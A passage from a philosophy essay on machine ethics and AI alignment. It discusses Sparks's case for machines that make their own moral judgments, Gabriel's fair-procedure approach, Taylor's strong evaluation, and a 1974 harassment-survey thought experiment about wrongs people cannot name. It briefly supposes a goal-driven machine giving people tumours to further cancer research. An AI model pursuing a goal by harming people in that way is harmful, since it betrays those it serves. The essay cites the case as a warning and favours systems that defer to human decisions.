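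### Machines that make moral judgments

Sparks, in *Machines and Moral Judgment*, thinks that preferences are the wrong target, and that a generally capable system has to ask for itself what is good. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A machine that pursues any fixed goal can do great harm. If someone tells it to cure cancer, it might give people tumours so that it can run more experiments.
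2. The computer scientist Stuart Russell therefore proposes that machines should try to satisfy people's preferences, start out uncertain what these are, and learn about them by watching what people do.
3. But people sometimes prefer terrible things, and a whole society may share the preference.
4. So even if a machine knows that an action would satisfy everyone's preferences, it can still be an open question whether the action is good.
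5. In chess we can define a good move as one that makes winning more likely. A machine that does all sorts of things can't rely on any such definition.
6. So it needs to be able to ask whether an action is good, without treating the question as one about preferences or about any other fixed measure.

Sparks doesn't assume the machine would answer correctly. He thinks someone making a moral judgment is trying to get something right, and that the judgment also moves people to act. This is close to what Congdon says about articulation. A machine that made moral judgments could refuse to treat its own goals as final.

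The argument works well against any system that treats people's preferences as decisive. If a whole town enjoys tormenting one of its residents, a good assistant shouldn't help them do it. But Gabriel raises a serious objection to building a single moral doctrine into a powerful machine. Even if someone had discovered the truth about morality, he thinks it unlikely that evidence and reason alone would persuade everyone else, so building it in would impose the designers' values on people who reasonably disagreed.

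It would also be hard to check the machine's judgments. In *Morality first?*, Sharadin (2024) argues that human feedback produces a machine that people can teach to think whatever they like about morality. He says it is less like a scale than like a machine that repeats what somebody has told it things weigh. LaCroix and Luccioni argue that nobody can build a benchmark that measures how ethical a system is, since existing attempts assume moral realism without defending it. They suggest asking whose values a system follows instead. That question is useful, but it doesn't follow that values are "unambiguously relative", as they also claim, because we can know exactly whose values a plantation's rules express and still think those values mistaken.

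A machine can make moral judgments without acting on them against everyone's wishes, which makes Sparks's proposal look less dangerous. Suppose a hospital uses a system to plan discharges, and the system finds that a rule everyone accepts sends frail patients home at two in the morning. It could raise the problem with the ward sister and leave the decision to her. She might then see something she had missed, or explain what the system had overlooked.

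Some wrongs are partly shaped by words, and these are probably the ones a machine could learn least about on its own. To learn what counts as an insult in a particular office, for example, it would have to pay attention to the people who work there, and its own suggestions might change what counts as one.

### Standards that come from outside

A machine that asked whether its own goals were good would be doing something close to what Taylor calls strong evaluation. One objection is that no machine can do this, because its standards come from outside. Developers choose the reward function, or hire the people whose ratings produce it, and the machine only ranks its options by that function. On this view, the machine is like the hungry swimmer, except that other people set its goals.

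But people's standards come from outside too. Ruth learned the idea that envy is small-minded from others, probably before she was ten. If an outside origin ruled out strong evaluation, nobody would be a strong evaluator. Taylor's account requires that she be able to go back over what she learned and find that it misstates what matters.

Sparks's version of the worry is better for this reason. He says that an agent with a specified reward function lacks "reflective distance" from the goal of maximising it. It can work out that one route to the reward is longer than another, but it can't assess whether the reward is worth having. Russell's machines look more promising because they start out uncertain about what people want. But after watching people for long enough, they might become certain, and then they too would have no open question about what to pursue. Sparks thinks the machine would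 need a kind of uncertainty that lasts. He admits he doesn't know what kind, but sees no reason to think it impossible.

Another difficulty has more to do with feeling than with the origin of standards. Ruth's articulation can be faithful to the unease she felt before she had a word for it. A machine might produce excellent sentences about what matters to it without any such feeling behind them. In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) argues from functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by the role it plays and not by what it is made of. She concludes that some current reasoning models are already agents of an early kind, because they respond to reasons to some degree. On this view, a machine could have a sense of importance if some internal state played the same role as Ruth's unease, such as drawing its attention back to the unadvertised post before it could describe what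 was wrong. But many philosophers reject functionalism, and Sekatskaya herself thinks that what people find salient, and how their thoughts feel to them, most likely depend on human neurophysiology.

Fluent talk about values won't settle whether a system holds them. People in the choice-blindness experiments talked fluently about views they had never held, and a language model has learned from a vast number of people explaining themselves. It would be more informative to check whether a system acts on standards before anyone asks about them, as the farmer does when he sits up with his neighbour's cow.

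### A fair procedure among people who disagree

In *Machine Ethics or AI Alignment?*, Vishwanath and Slavkovik contrast researchers in machine ethics, who mostly start from moral theories, with researchers in AI alignment, who mostly look for values that people share. Gabriel, who belongs with the second group, argues that the main task is to find principles that people with different moral beliefs can all regard as fair, and he considers three ways to find them.

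One approach is to look for principles that people already accept for different reasons. A believer may support human rights because life is sacred, and her neighbour may support them because they have worked well in practice. Another is John Rawls's *veil of ignorance*, which asks what people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society or their own moral beliefs. Gabriel suggests that they would want AI to be safe and under some human control, and might insist that it benefit the people who are worst off. The third is to combine people's views using a voting rule or similar method. But people's preferences are often inconsistent, and theorems show that no rule for combining them can have every feature we would like.

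The best argument for a fair procedure is that people can use it without first agreeing on what makes moral judgments true. They can also repeat it to revise the principles if a new moral concept changes what they care about. A machine with one moral theory built in might have no way to detect such a change.

But people can agree on a word without agreeing on what it means. Gabriel describes a survey of 84 documents on AI ethics. It found that the documents converged on five principles, including transparency, privacy, and justice and fairness, but differed substantially over what the principles meant and how to apply them. The largest share of the documents came from companies, and regions such as Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America were underrepresented.

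The main objection is that a fair procedure can produce an unfair result if the people who take part share a blind spot. Gabriel recognizes this danger and says that designers may need to restrict the use of AI in oppressive practices, even ones with widespread support in a society. This seems right, but the judgment that a practice is oppressive can't come from a vote among the people who support it. So a fair procedure still needs some moral judgments that it didn't produce, and its defenders have to argue for those on other grounds.

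### Wrongs that people can't report

Vishwanath and Slavkovik warn that a system may make harmful decisions about marginalised people if its designers leave them out. But people can take part in a procedure and still be unable to report a wrong.

Imagine that in 1974, a year before anyone coined the term "sexual harassment", a large American company wants a system to improve working life. It gives all 600 of its women a form with boxes for pay, hours, safety and "other". Ninety of them have put up with a boss's advances. Five mention it under "other", in five different ways. The other 85 leave the box empty, because they think it is a private matter or can't say what the complaint would be. Two hundred women complain about the canteen. A system that counts the complaints will report that the canteen is the biggest problem, and that a handful of women have trouble getting on with their managers.

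The survey included these women and counted every form equally. If the company repeated the survey a few years later with the new phrase printed beside a box, many more of the 90 might tick that box, although what their bosses did in 1974 wouldn't have changed.

The veil of ignorance might do somewhat better, since a man who thought he might turn out to be a typist would want to know what typists have to put up with. But he could guard only against problems he had heard about or could imagine. If the typists had never told anyone what they put up with, even each other, he might ask only for minor improvements, such as better chairs.

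A language model could help by detecting what a count misses. It might find that five answers under "other" resemble one another, even though they share few words. If the system labels them "personality clashes" and asks the women to confirm, some probably will, just as Congdon's Antonio settles too quickly on "theft". The company could instead ask the women whether they would like to meet without their managers and discuss what to call their experience. That would be slower, and they might disagree, but it is much closer to what happened in Farley's class. The women could also reject a word before the system had applied it to everyone.

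The company would also have to keep the original answers. If it stored only the categories, nobody could reread the answers once a better word existed and discover that the five women had been describing the same thing.

Some people will never be able to describe the wrongs done to them. A baby can't report that a nurse handles him roughly, and a woman with advanced dementia can't object when two nurses mock her. Gabriel's idea of interests is most useful here, because a system can take account of the baby's pain without asking him to describe it. The mockery is harder to take into account, because somebody else has to notice it and explain why it is wrong, and the woman can't correct their mistakes.
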